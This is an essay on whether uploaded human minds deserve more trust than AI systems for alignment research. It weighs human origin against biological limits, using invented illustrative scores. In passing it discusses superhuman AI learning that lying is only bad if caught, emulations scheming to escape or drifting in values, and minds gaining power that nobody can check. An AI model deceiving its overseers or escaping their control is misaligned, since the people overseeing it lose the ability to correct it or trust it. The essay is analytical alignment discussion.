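# Whole brain emulations as a test case for trusting human-derived minds

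## What a brain emulation is and why its trustworthiness is disputed

A whole brain emulation, also called an upload or an em, is a program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. No human emulation exists, and nobody is close to making one. The idea matters to the debate over artificial intelligence because some of the people who most expect superhuman AI to end in disaster would let uploaded humans work on preventing it, but not an AI system of similar ability. Both would be software, and the obvious difference is that the upload used to be a person.

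An AI system, or any other powerful mind, is aligned if what it pursues is good for the people its actions affect. Alignment is separate from skill, since a system can be very good at achieving an awful goal. Alignment is hard to secure because developers do not write a modern AI system's aims into it directly. They train it by adjusting a vast quantity of internal numbers until its behaviour looks right, and many different aims could produce the same good behaviour. Alignment pessimists expect attempts to align superhuman AI with present methods and understanding to fail. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and Nate Soares, his long-time colleague there. MIRI (2024) said in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction.

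### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

The usual definition of an emulation comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's technical roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which describes a three-step procedure. First, technicians scan a brain in fine detail. In practice this means removing the brain, fixing it chemically and slicing it, so the person must already be dead. Next, software turns the images into an inventory of neurons and synapses (the junctions between neurons) and adds rules for how each part changes over time. Finally, a computer runs the model along with a simulated body and perhaps simulated surroundings.

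Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulating a brain from simulating one. A brain in state x(t) with input I moves to its next state by some rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output depends on its state: O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own state X(t) and its own rule F. The model *simulates* the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same input, it gives nearly the same output. It *emulates* the brain only if F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The outputs then match because the inner workings match. Real brains are noisy and very plausibly chaotic, so no model would track the original exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore accept a weaker standard, that the model stay within the range of behaviour expected of the original under the same noise.

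*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) keeps the 2008 definition and applies it to a language model trained on one person's diary. The model would write convincingly in the diarist's style and voice the diarist's opinions. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. The diary model lacks fidelity, the usual term for how closely a program reproduces the mechanisms of the original brain and not only its outward behaviour. Fidelity bears directly on trust because trust matters most in situations with no precedent in the record. The diary model might predict what a colleague will do in a situation she has faced a hundred times, but such predictions require little trust.

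It is not yet known how much detail an emulation needs. The roadmap lists eleven possible levels, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll of the workshop's participants, answers centred on levels four to six, which range from networks of firing neurons to the concentrations of chemicals inside those neurons. Emulation depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which is that below some size, a simplified description can replace the details without changing what happens at larger scales. If the brain has no such cut-off, emulation is infeasible.

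"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" ranks degrees of success. A program might show generic brain activity such as sleeping and waking, or the full range of human behaviour and learning, without emulating a particular person. The next degree up, the "individual brain emulation", is the one that matters for trust. Its activity resembles that of the original brain more than that of any other, and it has to respond correctly and keep most of the person's memories and skills. The criteria don't mention values. A program that responds correctly would presumably share many of the person's values, but it could meet the criteria, be recognisable as a particular woman, and still differ from her in ways that her friends would mind very much.

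In their 2008 account, Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that engineers could build an emulation with little understanding of the whole system. People who call emulations the safe option often overlook this. The engineers would need a list of the parts, the local rules and some broad knowledge of low-level processes, but not insight into how the parts produce intelligence. The team that switched on the first emulation might therefore be no better able to infer its motives from its workings than today's developers are with a trained AI system. If the team trusted it, it would be because they had known the person who was emulated, or people like her.

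Human brain emulation is still hypothetical. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 assessment, reports that neither the scanning nor the models are close to ready for a human brain, and that the most advanced simulation of a whole organism is of a worm that moves but cannot learn. It also expresses doubt that emulation will arrive before human-level AI. These are strong objections to uploading as a plan, but much weaker ones to using it as a test of what one is prepared to trust. The pessimists have published their positions on that question.

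### What the pessimists recommend

Yudkowsky gave the shortest version of his position in a comment thread on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, a post written for the forum LessWrong's review of posts from 2022. The post sorted alignment researchers into two camps and put Yudkowsky with the "Poets", who hope to solve problems on paper before they turn up in real systems. He objected that solutions on paper will not work, and neither will tinkering with systems too weak to be dangerous and hoping that the results carry over to strong ones. His message to humanity was "back off and augment". When another commenter asked how augmented people would succeed, he answered that they could do it however they liked, once they no longer expected things to work that sometimes don't.

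"Augment" could mean gene editing, brain implants or something else. MIRI's 2024 update mentions uploading by name in a footnote. According to the footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability and "should instead pursue human cognitive enhancement (e.g., via uploading)", leaving alignment to the smarter humans or "(trans)humans" who result. The update is written in the first person by MIRI's incoming chief executive, whom MIRI's newsletter identifies as Malo Bourgon, so this is his report of two colleagues' views. He begins the footnote by saying that people at MIRI have different levels of hope about the research, and it would be a mistake to read the sentence as the institute's official position.

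Another footnote in the update credits Soares with a proposal that goes further. If regulators halted AI development, they would have trouble telling when it was safe to resume. Researchers could avoid much of that difficulty by giving up on building a general AI from scratch and pursuing whole brain emulation or cognitive enhancement instead, where "the risks are far lower and success criteria are a lot clearer". The claim about success criteria is easy to accept, because an emulation of a known person can be compared with her record and with what her surviving friends know of her, while nobody has a comparable standard for a new kind of mind. The footnote gives no argument for the disputed claim that the risks are far lower.

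Yudkowsky has been less reassuring than the footnote. In a 2023 interview he listed uploading among several long shots, alongside using neurofeedback to train people to rationalise less. He said one might slice and scan a brain, run the upload, and then upgrade it or speed it up. He called these steps quite dangerous but said they lack the utter lethality of AI. He thus prefers uploading as the lesser of two hazards. He also saw a limit to the benefit of starting from humans. Breeding people to be nicer than anyone has ever been, he said, would push them outside the range that human psychology evolved to handle, and strange things would happen to them.

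The fullest statement of the case is a page titled *Why would making humans smarter help?* on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It contains two arguments, one about what smarter humans could do and one about what they would want. The pessimists usually present them together, and most of the problems with emulations come from the second.

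### Trusting ability and trusting motives

The argument about ability starts with the alchemists, who kept believing they could turn lead into gold. At their level of skill, they couldn't tell knowing how to do it from merely thinking they knew. On the website's account, alignment researchers are now in the same position, so their confidence in a solution is poor evidence that it works. Ordinary science survives such overconfidence because its errors come to light without doing unbearable harm, but a mistake in aligning a superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. Some people do better than the alchemists. Einstein, for example, worked out general relativity from faint hints in the data, long before satellite clocks could have made the theory unavoidable. Humans one or two steps more capable than Einstein or John von Neumann might notice their own rationalising and stop being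 systematically overconfident.

Taken alone, this is a reason to seek more intelligence from any source, and AI companies hope to get it from AI. If Anyone Builds It replies that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would have to be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check whether its proposals were safe.

The second reply also applies to enhanced humans. If today's researchers cannot tell a sound alignment proposal from an unsound one, they cannot reliably judge the work of an uploaded genius either. She could explain it to them, but at some point they would have to take her word. The argument about ability therefore depends on the argument about motives, because the weaker one thinks ordinary researchers are, the more the plan relies on the honesty and goodwill of whoever replaces them.

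The pessimists cannot argue that greater intelligence will give an enhanced human good motives. According to the MIRI update, Yudkowsky and his co-founders set up the institute to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He concluded that he had been completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. So any reason to trust an enhanced human must have existed before the enhancement.

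The website's reason is that humans come "pre-aligned". It says that the smartest people alive have the same basic prosocial motivations as everyone else, and that augmented people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions. It describes an enormous gulf in thinking and motivation between humans and AI systems, even those trained to sound human. This argument rests more on common experience than on proof. It has some force, since very clever people are not noticeably different morally from everyone else. But that experience is of people who have bodies, live among other people and are about as clever as people have always been.

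Yudkowsky and Soares seem aware of this, because they attach conditions. The candidates should be visibly altruistic from the start, gain intelligence only slowly, and work inside a well-designed institution with good incentives. They need only become clever enough to design an AI that is truly aligned and stable, rather than stay stable themselves while growing into minds millions of times larger. Even then, Yudkowsky and Soares concede on the website, it is entirely reasonable to worry about a power grab.

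The page never mentions uploading. It discusses biotechnology and genetically engineered geniuses, who would need years or decades for the work after governments had stopped AI development. Uploading looks attractive partly because it might shorten that wait. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would do thirty years of thinking in about eleven days. But that speed is hard to reconcile with slow enhancement, or with an institution whose other members think at the ordinary rate. The detailed argument for good motives therefore covers modestly improved people with bodies, while the footnote in MIRI's update gives uploading as its example.

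People who favour enhancement disagree about this gap. In a LessWrong thread titled *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a commenter who works on gene editing prefers genetics to uploads because edited people "can't make a million copies of themselves in a few hours" and because biology has natural speed limits. Another commenter prefers emulation, and thinks a group of emulated people could improve themselves together and share new hardware as it appeared, so that none of them gained a decisive advantage. This commenter also expects coordination to get easier as the group grew more capable and more rational. The two disagree about what happens once copying and speed are available, and neither claims that an upload would wake with alien values. The second commenter's answer assumes that the group agrees to share before anyone gains a lead.

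*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* states that an emulation would be, in a sense, an aligned or mostly aligned general AI, but also that an uploaded human would be extremely powerful and disconnected from humanity. It opposes the research for other reasons. The two claims may not both stay true for long, since power and isolation might wear away the alignment that the emulation began with.

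Suppose alignment researchers have worked for twenty years with a colleague they trust completely. She dies after agreeing to a brain scan, and a faithful emulation of her wakes in a simulated office, running at ordinary speed and remembering all of them. They speed her up until one of their days is 2.7 years of hers. They make ten thousand copies of her. Then they edit the copies to make them smarter, or the copies ask permission to edit themselves. She is still a mind that came from a human being throughout. At which step should her colleagues stop trusting her, and what that made her trustworthy would she have lost by then?

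## Human origin and biological limits as two grounds for trust

When the dead researcher's colleagues ask whether they still trust her emulation, they could mean several things. They might want her to judge a proposed method for aligning AI systems. For that, they need her to report what she finds, even if her own favourite idea doesn't work. They might put her in charge of a project that lasts thirty years in subjective time, or time as she experiences it. Then they also need her aims to stay good throughout, while less than a fortnight passes for the people who know her best. Or the project might succeed so well that whoever directs the result holds decisive power, meaning that nobody else can check or reverse what they do.

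Honest reporting, lasting good aims and fitness for decisive power don't always occur together in ordinary people. A scientist who reported her data scrupulously for forty years could still make a vindictive head of state, and one who held the same admirable aims all her life could fudge results to serve them. Colleagues can test honest reporting, at least partly, by repeating some of the work, but they can't test in advance whether someone will keep her aims for decades. If she handles decisive power badly, they will find out too late to do anything about it.

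Joe Carlsmith relies on a similar distinction in his essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that an AI's alien drives will end in catastrophe once the system is powerful enough. He thinks the concern has real force but is less worried than they are, especially about AI systems of intermediate ability, because a safe AI need not have long-term motives that people would be happy to see it pursue extremely hard. The same should hold for an emulation, whose colleagues can let her run experiments without agreeing to put her in charge of the world.

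But the smaller request can grow into the larger one, because the people who build a superintelligence are well placed to keep it. *If Anyone Builds It* describes the remaining difficulty with enhanced researchers as a principal-agent problem, in which someone who acts on behalf of others has interests of her own. It concedes that such problems matter much more in a group whose task is to create superintelligence.

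### What human origin supplies

Human origin means the brain structure, innate drives, upbringing, memories and values that a mind has because it came from a human. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI built on the brain's principles at the Astera Institute, gives the most detailed account of why any of this should make a mind kind. He explains the basic idea in *Two subsystems*, a post in his series on brain-like AI that he last revised in January 2026.

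Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum. It starts life producing random output and becomes useful through experience. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome specifies how it works. It runs fixed reactions such as goosebumps and sends the reward signals that train the Learning Subsystem. A squirrel's cortex and a human's may use vaguely similar learning algorithms. In a comparison Byrnes calls oversimplified, the two animals learn to do very different things because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards high social status.

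On this account, sympathy, guilt, loyalty and the sense of fairness all grow out of innate drives in the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes argues that intelligence doesn't require them, citing high-functioning sociopaths, a couple of whom he has known well. They understood science, language and other people, and could carry out elaborate plans. They could also answer quiz questions about what was honourable, but the answers did not motivate them. He compares ethical persuasion to telling someone that she ought to put pebbles in her ears. She will keep asking why, and won't be persuaded unless the reasons appeal to something that already motivates her. An AI developer could therefore include a drive like curiosity, which a learning system probably needs, leave out sympathy, and add a drive that no animal has had, such as a desire to increase a bank balance.

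The drive that matters most for honest reporting is what Byrnes calls Approval Reward in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025). When two people pay attention to each other, each finds the other's pleasure rewarding and the other's displeasure unpleasant. The effect also occurs when the other person is only imagined, so most people take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching. Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever the owner notices it obeying the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to develop a desire to be noticed obeying, which would be a much worse trait in a colleague than pride in following the rules.

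*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) draws the contrast most sharply for superhuman AI, which does not exist yet. Byrnes expects such systems to search for whatever actions best achieve an objective, as reinforcement learning (training by reward) and planning algorithms already do. Such a search turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Evolution gave humans social instincts that restrain this tendency, and nobody yet knows how to write the equivalent for a machine. He exempts today's language models because he thinks they get nearly all their abilities from imitating people, most of whom are not ruthless. A commenter replied that developers' growing use of reinforcement learning should make him less sure. Byrnes answers the broader worry by arguing that imitation can't take a system far beyond human knowledge, so any system that reaches superintelligence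 will have lost the protection imitation gave it.

The neuroscience is also unfinished. Byrnes's preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts: a sketch* (2026) tries to explain how learned concepts such as "this person is insulting me" trigger innate reactions, even though the genome could not have anticipated the form those concepts take in the brain. He assembles a possible mechanism from known brain circuitry, but the cell groups that he thinks produce compassion and spite remain hypothetical. The claim that humans have some innate social drives, and that sociopaths have fewer, is much easier to accept than his proposed circuitry. For an emulation, that weaker claim may be enough, because a faithful copy would carry the drives even if nobody had identified them. An AI programmer would first have to find out what they are.

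An emulation would carry the nasty human motives too. Byrnes lists jealousy, status-seeking and spite among the products of the same instincts. Beren Millidge's case against human enhancement in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) centres on such motives. He says humans are known to have selfish drives for power, pleasure and status, to be capable of complex betrayals, and to get worse when they gain power or wealth. He denies that human biology is a special source of good values. In his view, the morals people most want an AI to have are mainly cultural and linguistic, and people acquire them through teaching that often goes against their selfish wants.

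If Millidge is right, upbringing supplies most of what makes human origin a reason for trust, and an AI that has learned from a vast amount of human writing has had some of that upbringing. The best reply is Byrnes's example of sociopaths, who grew up with the same language and moral teaching as everyone else but learned moral rules without gaining the usual motive to follow them. However, a few unusual people can't show how much innate drives contribute in the rest of the population, and Millidge accepts that values come partly from innate rewards. A moral upbringing probably works only on a mind that cares what its teachers think.

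*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply to Millidge, offers a more general argument that does not depend on any theory of the brain. It assumes that a mind's values vary fairly smoothly with how the mind is made. People who grow up in present societies have pretty good values, so somewhat modified people who grow up in somewhat modified societies should too. Like the pessimists' case, the argument covers only modest improvements, and a thousandfold increase in speed may not be modest.

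According to the same reply, people judge whether values are good by consulting their own, so what they count as good largely matches the values humans already have. Producing a similar mind by a similar process is therefore a decent strategy for getting values they will approve of. *A case for AI alignment being difficult* gives a compatible ranking: if human values depend heavily on human evolutionary history, then intelligent aliens would be less aligned than humans, and AI systems with default values would be less aligned than the aliens. Enhancing a human thus starts from the values by which people will judge the result. An enhanced human is also easier to predict. Voters and researchers have met people, so they have some idea what a million human Einsteins would be like, but they have much less idea what to expect from a million copies of a new kind of mind.

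But this argument can shift from trust in humans to mere fondness for them. In the reply's example, enhanced humans build a huge dome and make everything outside it uninhabitable, killing everybody else. The reply calls this very bad but says that the future would still be human, and that this is pretty important. Perhaps it is, but the people outside the dome had no reason to trust its builders, despite their shared origin.

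### What biological limits supply

A person with a biological body exists as one copy and runs at one speed. She ages and dies, depends on other people, and has almost no access to the workings of her own brain. These limits are inconvenient for her, but they greatly reassure the people around her. However gifted she is, she has to sleep, and a few ordinary people can overpower her while she does.

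The reply to Millidge contains the fullest list of such effects, although it discusses genetically enhanced people rather than emulations. Enhanced people would still be expensive to raise and would eat about as much as anyone else, so a person of average intelligence would remain worth employing. Because they would need the same air and water as everyone else, it would be awkward for them to ruin the environment for others. They would also live under the same laws. According to the reply, a law that stops people from manipulating an enhanced child's parents out of their property would naturally protect the Amish too. Since the children would grow up in many families and countries, no single organisation would control them all.

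Biological limits also give other people time and opportunities to notice wrongdoing. A human conspirator needs accomplices and months of preparation, and most people are bad at hiding their intentions. Millidge is right that nobody can reliably read a human's thoughts, whereas developers can inspect a good deal of an AI system's reasoning, so detection among humans depends on behaviour, witnesses and delay. Punishment works because an offender has only one body, which can be locked up. If every other safeguard fails, a tyrant eventually dies. Slow change also helps with milder failures, since friends may see a colleague growing bitter over several years and do something about it.

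Lack of access to one's own brain is easy to overlook as a biological limit, but it might be the most important one for keeping good aims. A commenter on *6 reasons* suggested that people's inner sense of others' approval is hard to cheat because they can't edit their minds. Another commenter reported cheating it by replacing the imagined person whose approval counted with a fictional character of their own choosing. This commenter described having been pathologically selfless, then afterwards feeling pride in doing selfish things and being hardly affected by the deaths of loved ones. This is weak evidence, since it is one anonymous person's account of an inner change. But that person used only imagination, and an emulation with access to her own software could adjust the same reactions directly.

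Most of these restraints work through other people, which makes it hard to treat limits as separate from origin. Byrnes asks how institutions would look if their designers assumed that anyone might be a thief. A household that buys a burglar alarm would have to wonder whether it could trust the installer, the people vouching for the installer, and so on through the police, the judges and the soldiers with access to weapons. He thinks no society has ever had rules that could survive under that assumption. Real institutions survive because something like 99% of people want to follow norms and will go to some trouble to punish those who break them. Even these defences are imperfect. Byrnes says a former boss of his, whom he considers a high-functioning sociopath, is now head of research at a major American university.

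Biological limits make it possible to catch and punish one bad person, but somebody has to want to do it. These limits also constrain a creature more if it has social drives, because exile and disgrace punish only someone who minds them.

### Comparing the four cases

People who compare a trusted colleague with an AI system usually change two things at once, because the colleague has a human origin and biological limits and the AI system has neither. A fair comparison needs all four combinations of origin and limits, including an AI with limits like a person's. Such an AI would exist as one copy, run at human speed on hardware that wears out, be unable to inspect or rewrite itself, and depend on others for what it needs.

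Suppose each mind runs an alignment project for a year, and its score is the probability that it does nothing its colleagues would regard as a betrayal. The scores below are invented, only to show how the comparison works.

| | Biological limits, or comparable ones | No such limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Human origin** | Ordinary person: 0.95 | Emulation: 0.70 |
| **AI origin** | AI held to human-like limits: 0.60 | AI without limits: 0.10 |

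Human origin adds 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 among minds with limits and 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 among minds without them. Limits add 0.25 for a human and 0.50 for an AI. The full gap between the ordinary person and the unlimited AI is 0.85, and the share due to origin depends on which is removed first. If human origin is removed first, it accounts for 0.35 of the gap, or 41%. If limits are removed first, origin accounts for 0.60, or 71%. The table gives no reason to prefer either order, and the average of the two shares, 56%, doesn't describe any of the four minds.

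The comparison changes again if we look at failures. With limits, the chance of betrayal is 0.05 for the person and 0.40 for the AI, so human origin makes betrayal eight times less likely. Without limits, the chances are 0.30 and 0.90, and origin makes it three times less likely. Removing the limits therefore makes origin matter more if we measure its effect as a difference, which rises from 0.35 to 0.60, but less if we measure it as a ratio. Anyone who says that trust in people is "mostly" about their being human has chosen which factor to consider first and whether to use differences or ratios, probably without noticing.

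In this example the two grounds partly substitute for each other, since each adds more to the score when the other is missing. This would not always be true. The 0.60 for an AI with limits assumes that it lives among humans who will catch and punish it. Byrnes's argument suggests that enforcement would break down in a society made up mostly of similar AI systems with no innate wish to uphold norms. If the AI's score dropped to 0.20 as a result, human origin would add 0.75 for a mind with limits and 0.60 for a mind without them. Limits would then add more to the score of a mind with a human origin than to the score of one without.

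Millidge thinks that human origin confers no special advantage, and that developers' ability to pause, copy, edit and monitor an AI makes it the easier mind to align. He would presumably raise both AI scores in the table, perhaps above the human ones. The table can't resolve this disagreement, because people have long experience of only one of its four cases, the ordinary person with a body.

The scores would also depend on what the colleagues were trusting the mind to do. Limits matter a lot for honest reporting, because colleagues can repeat the work and a reputation takes years to rebuild. For decisive power, the left-hand column is almost empty by definition, because someone whom nobody can check has already escaped equality, detection and punishment. The remaining grounds for trusting her are her mortality, the slowness of her own change, and her character. Anyone who proposes giving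 an emulation decisive power is therefore relying almost entirely on its human origin.

### The argument from emulation, premise by premise

Emulation looks like the ideal way to separate the two grounds, because it seems to remove the limits and leave the origin in place. The argument runs:

1. An emulation keeps the human origin of the person it copies.
2. It loses her biological limits.
3. So if there is reason to trust it less than her, the reason is the loss of those limits.

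An emulation keeps its human origin only to the extent that the copy is accurate. Even a perfect copy, which has the same drives, may not have what those drives respond to. Approval Reward, for example, depends on having people whose approval matters. If the researcher runs a thousand times faster than her friends, the circuit is intact, but for most of her waking life it can respond only to other emulations or her own memories.

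Byrnes thinks human aims may be less stable than an AI's. An AI that wants to cure cancer, he argues, would also want to keep wanting it until it succeeds. People endorse roughly the desires that would impress their friends and idols, and he sees no strong force that keeps those desires fixed, though he allows for exceptions. The people around someone may therefore have helped keep her aims steady before emulation. On his account, human origin is a good reason to expect decent aims but a rather poor reason to expect the same aims in thirty years.

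An emulation can also have limits. On her first morning in the simulated office, the researcher exists as one copy, running at ordinary speed on someone else's computer. She depends on others more than she ever did in life, because they can switch her off. Millidge complains that nobody can pause a human brain, restore it to an earlier state or run several versions of it to compare them. He grants that the neuroscience needed to do so would be practically equivalent to uploading. The technology that frees the researcher from her body would therefore give her supervisors powers they never had over a person. But her limits are no longer guaranteed as they were by biology, because the owner of the hardware can lift them and may have strong reasons to do so.

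Suppose the owner does lift the limits, and the emulation's colleagues sensibly trust her less. The loss of limits could explain this in two ways. The limits may have kept her from doing things she always half wanted to do. Or she may be exactly as good as she was, but her colleagues have lost their evidence, since everything they know about her comes from a life with limits. The reply to Millidge observes that most humans would not kill anyone "in normal circumstances", and so far those circumstances have always included a body. A score of 0.70 could mean that emulations of good people are mostly fine and sometimes turn out badly, or equally that they are all fine or all dreadful and nobody knows which. In the second case, experience with early emulations might restore trust completely without restoring any limits.

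The argument also depends on the unstated premise that nothing else relevant to trust has changed, but a great deal has. She has lost her body, and with it hunger, illness and touch, except as far as the engineers have simulated them. This complicates the division between human origin and biological limits, because the body imposes the limits and also sends the Steering Subsystem the signals that drive human motivation. Her surroundings are artificial. Her legal standing is uncertain, so she may be unable to own anything, make a binding contract or complain to a court, and her family may have held a funeral for her. Grief or resentment could make a person in that position untrustworthy even if she were no faster or more numerous than before. The copy may also contain undetected errors.

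Changing her conditions in stages avoids this problem. She would first run as a single copy at ordinary speed, with no editing, among the same colleagues and with the best legal protection they can arrange. If, to continue with invented numbers, her score fell from 0.95 to 0.90, that 0.05 drop would be the combined effect of the changes in her body, surroundings and legal position and any copying errors. If the score then fell to 0.70 as the owner lifted the limits, lifting them would account for only 0.20, not the 0.25 implied by the simple argument. The individual limits can't have fixed shares either, since access to her own software is more dangerous if she can use it for a thousand years before anybody checks on her. But the right baseline for judging what speed, copying and editing do to her is the emulation on its first morning, because the woman who died differed from it in too many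 other ways.

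## An exact copy of a person, at ordinary speed and much faster

Suppose the scan missed nothing, nobody has edited the researcher's emulation, and she runs at ordinary speed. She will respond to events as the researcher would have, apart from the noise that affects any brain. If she later wants different things, something that happened to her must have caused the change, and the same events would have changed the researcher too.

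Her colleagues can therefore trust the copy that morning about as much as they trusted the researcher the day before the scan. They will also misjudge the copy in the same ways they misjudged the researcher, so if the researcher was secretly an embezzler, the copy is too. It is harder to say how long their trust should last, because nobody has ever had the experiences that the copy is about to have.

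### From the first minute to the millionth

In an online argument about uploads, one participant pointed out that a faithful upload of an altruist would still be altruistic during the first minute after waking. Another agreed but asked about the 999,999th minute. At ordinary speed, that minute arrives after about 694 days, so the question is whether the upload would still be altruistic after nearly two years as an emulation.

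The sceptic worried that altruism may depend on the brain's capacity for empathy, which might stop working properly in someone who could no longer relate to ordinary people. The copy might see the danger and make protecting her values her first project, but evolution made the brain so tangled that her values could change before she learned how to protect them. This gradual change in what a mind cares about is called value drift, and it can happen without any copying error.

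Another participant doubted that altruism is as basic as altruists think. As a small child he had treasured his alphabet blocks, but he lost interest once he could picture every arrangement in his head. Perhaps people value one another partly because other people still surprise them, in which case a mind that could predict everyone's conversation might stop caring about them. When someone replied that many people wish no harm to those who bore them, and care about others for their own sake, he asked how anyone could know that about themselves. Nobody had a good answer, and introspection probably can't supply one. At ordinary speed, though, the emulation is no cleverer than the researcher was and finds her colleagues no duller than she did, so it would need either enhancement or a great deal of extra time to become indifferent in this way.

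The broadest objection was that a mind free of hunger, thirst, tiredness and the need to support a family, which take up most of a person's day, would be a new type of agent with no particular allegiance to humanity. Others replied that comfortable people rarely plan their lives around food, and that someone who cannot eat normally because of an illness is no less human. If hunger does turn out to matter, engineers can simulate it. When pressed, the objector conceded that a simulation with all the typical human limitations would probably want what humans want. He still denied that software could be human, just as a simulated piece of wood is not wood, but that dispute is about the word "human", and the emulation's colleagues need to know how she will behave.

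His concession covers some limitations better than others. A simulated stomach can send the same signals to the brainstem as a real one, so the emulation will feel hungry even if she knows where they come from. Mortality is different because much of its effect on people comes from knowing about it. An emulation who knows that her supervisors keep a backup cannot easily fear death as the original person did, however exact the copy. It is unclear whether that would make her more generous or more reckless.

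People who would like emulation to arrive before human-level AI tend to extend the first-minute argument. They argue that emulated people would be more powerful than people with bodies but would keep human values, so their judgement would deserve as much trust as anyone's. Consulting them would also cost little, so AI developers could put human judgement into many more of their decisions. Critics reply that their strange environment might make the early emulations behave unpredictably. At least one advocate accepts this but still favours emulation, because emulations would come very close to human values and AI systems by default would not. That is a fair comparison of where the two kinds of mind start, but it assumes that the emulation stays near her starting point for as long as the work takes.

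*3. Uploading*, a post in favor of giving uploads something close to human rights, argues that a faithful copy would have "all the same desires and drives as a human" and would therefore be upset at being treated as a slave or a second-class citizen. Exact copying is thus as good a reason to expect resentment as kindness. If the researcher would have turned against an employer who locked her in an office and never paid her, her colleagues should expect the same of the emulation, and its doing so would not mean the copying had failed.

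### Loyalty to the person who was copied

Cole Wyeth, who works on alignment theory, proposes a more modest hypothesis in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. His hypothesis, which he calls weak upload sufficiency, is that a typical emulation cares "at least a little bit" about its original. Given a comfortable virtual environment and secure hardware, the emulation of a psychologically normal person would want the original to survive and would try to remove dangers to her. The strong version holds that near-perfect alignment between the two is possible, and Wyeth thinks it is approximately true of some people but not all.

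Wyeth supports the weak version mostly by introspection. He would not exploit his own emulation, and he expects that as an emulation he would feel strongly attached to the original, even while running much faster. He says he already practises, half seriously, by not squashing bugs. He also lists exceptions. An emulation forced to work constantly for no reward might scheme to escape, torture could probably turn almost any emulation against its original, and an emulation running 10,000 times faster than everything around it might go insane. He believes any basically competent scheme would avoid the last problem. Elsewhere in the post he hopes that emulated people might do alignment research 100 times faster, but he doesn't say at what speed between 100 and 10,000 times the risk of insanity would begin.

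The hypothesis assumes a living original to care about, but the researcher is dead, so her emulation can be loyal only to her memory. Her colleagues need it to have goodwill towards them and towards strangers. Wyeth expects his own emulation to keep protecting his family and friends and trying to save the world, which is closer to what they need. But he expects this because he knows he cares about those things now. He doesn't believe in shared "human values", and advocates aligning a mind only to one particular person. On his view, the colleagues have to know which person the emulation came from, because they learn nothing from the fact that it came from a human.

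A commenter on the post makes the same point with examples, including a charming and almost completely amoral chief executive the commenter had met. A flawless upload of such a man would be dangerous. Wyeth answers that there should be more than ten emulated people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent ones could band together and enforce norms as people do now. This is sensible, but it relies on other emulations to restrain the dangerous ones, and so gives up the idea that a single copy is safe because it is accurate.

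He is unsure about the long run. He thinks that without deliberate countermeasures, an emulation made from a single scan would drift away from the original's state of mind and would have to keep studying her just to keep understanding her goals. He suspects that under most conditions the strong form of alignment eventually decays into the weak form, or something worse. Once the original is dead, the emulation can no longer study her, though it might be able to study a saved copy of her from the first morning instead.

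Another commenter thinks the decay would be quick. He says that he had different values ten years ago, so a copy of him running much faster would soon diverge. Wyeth replies that people usually endorse how their values have changed, and that he feels protective towards the man he was ten or fifteen years ago. The commenter finds this unconvincing because the person endorsing the change already has the new values. He roughly estimates that 70% of this endorsement is a tautology, 20% is people justifying their decisions in retrospect, and only about 10% is real consistency, meaning that the earlier self would have approved of the change if shown it in advance. He can imagine a version of himself after hundreds of years whom he would find horrifying.

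The commenter has the stronger argument from the point of view of the emulation's colleagues. They agreed to trust the woman who woke up on the first morning. If a later version of her tells them that she has thought about it for a long time and is happy with how she has changed, they learn very little, because she would probably say so whether the change was an improvement or a disaster. Her earlier self's opinion is more useful, but it also has limits. People are bad at predicting what they will want in ten years, as the same commenter says, and a good person may come to see that something she once valued was wrong.

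### A thousand times faster

The faster case differs only in speed. She has the same brain, memories and simulated office, but the computer runs all of it 1,000 times faster.

| What happens outside | Calendar time | Her time |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague speaks one sentence | 5 seconds | 83 minutes |
| They hold a short meeting | 10 minutes | 7 days |
| Her supervisor goes home and sleeps | 8 hours | 333 days |
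| The office closes from Friday evening to Monday morning | 63 hours | 7.2 years |
| A year passes | 1 year | 1,000 years |

If her supervisor starts the fast run at five in the afternoon, it reaches the 999,999th minute at 9:40 the next morning. The distant event that worries the sceptic might therefore happen overnight.

Running faster gives the old causes of drift more time to change her, though speed does not by itself give her any new motive. How much she changes depends on what happens in that time. A thousand years of quiet work on one problem might change her less than ten years of war or parenthood would change a person with a body. It might also change her beyond recognition, since small changes can add up if nothing reverses them. If the emulation reproduced ageing as faithfully as everything else, a researcher scanned at 55 would be 90 within thirteen days, and might well be senile.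 The engineers would presumably leave ageing out, but a mind whose brain stays middle-aged for centuries is no longer quite an exact copy of anything that has lived.

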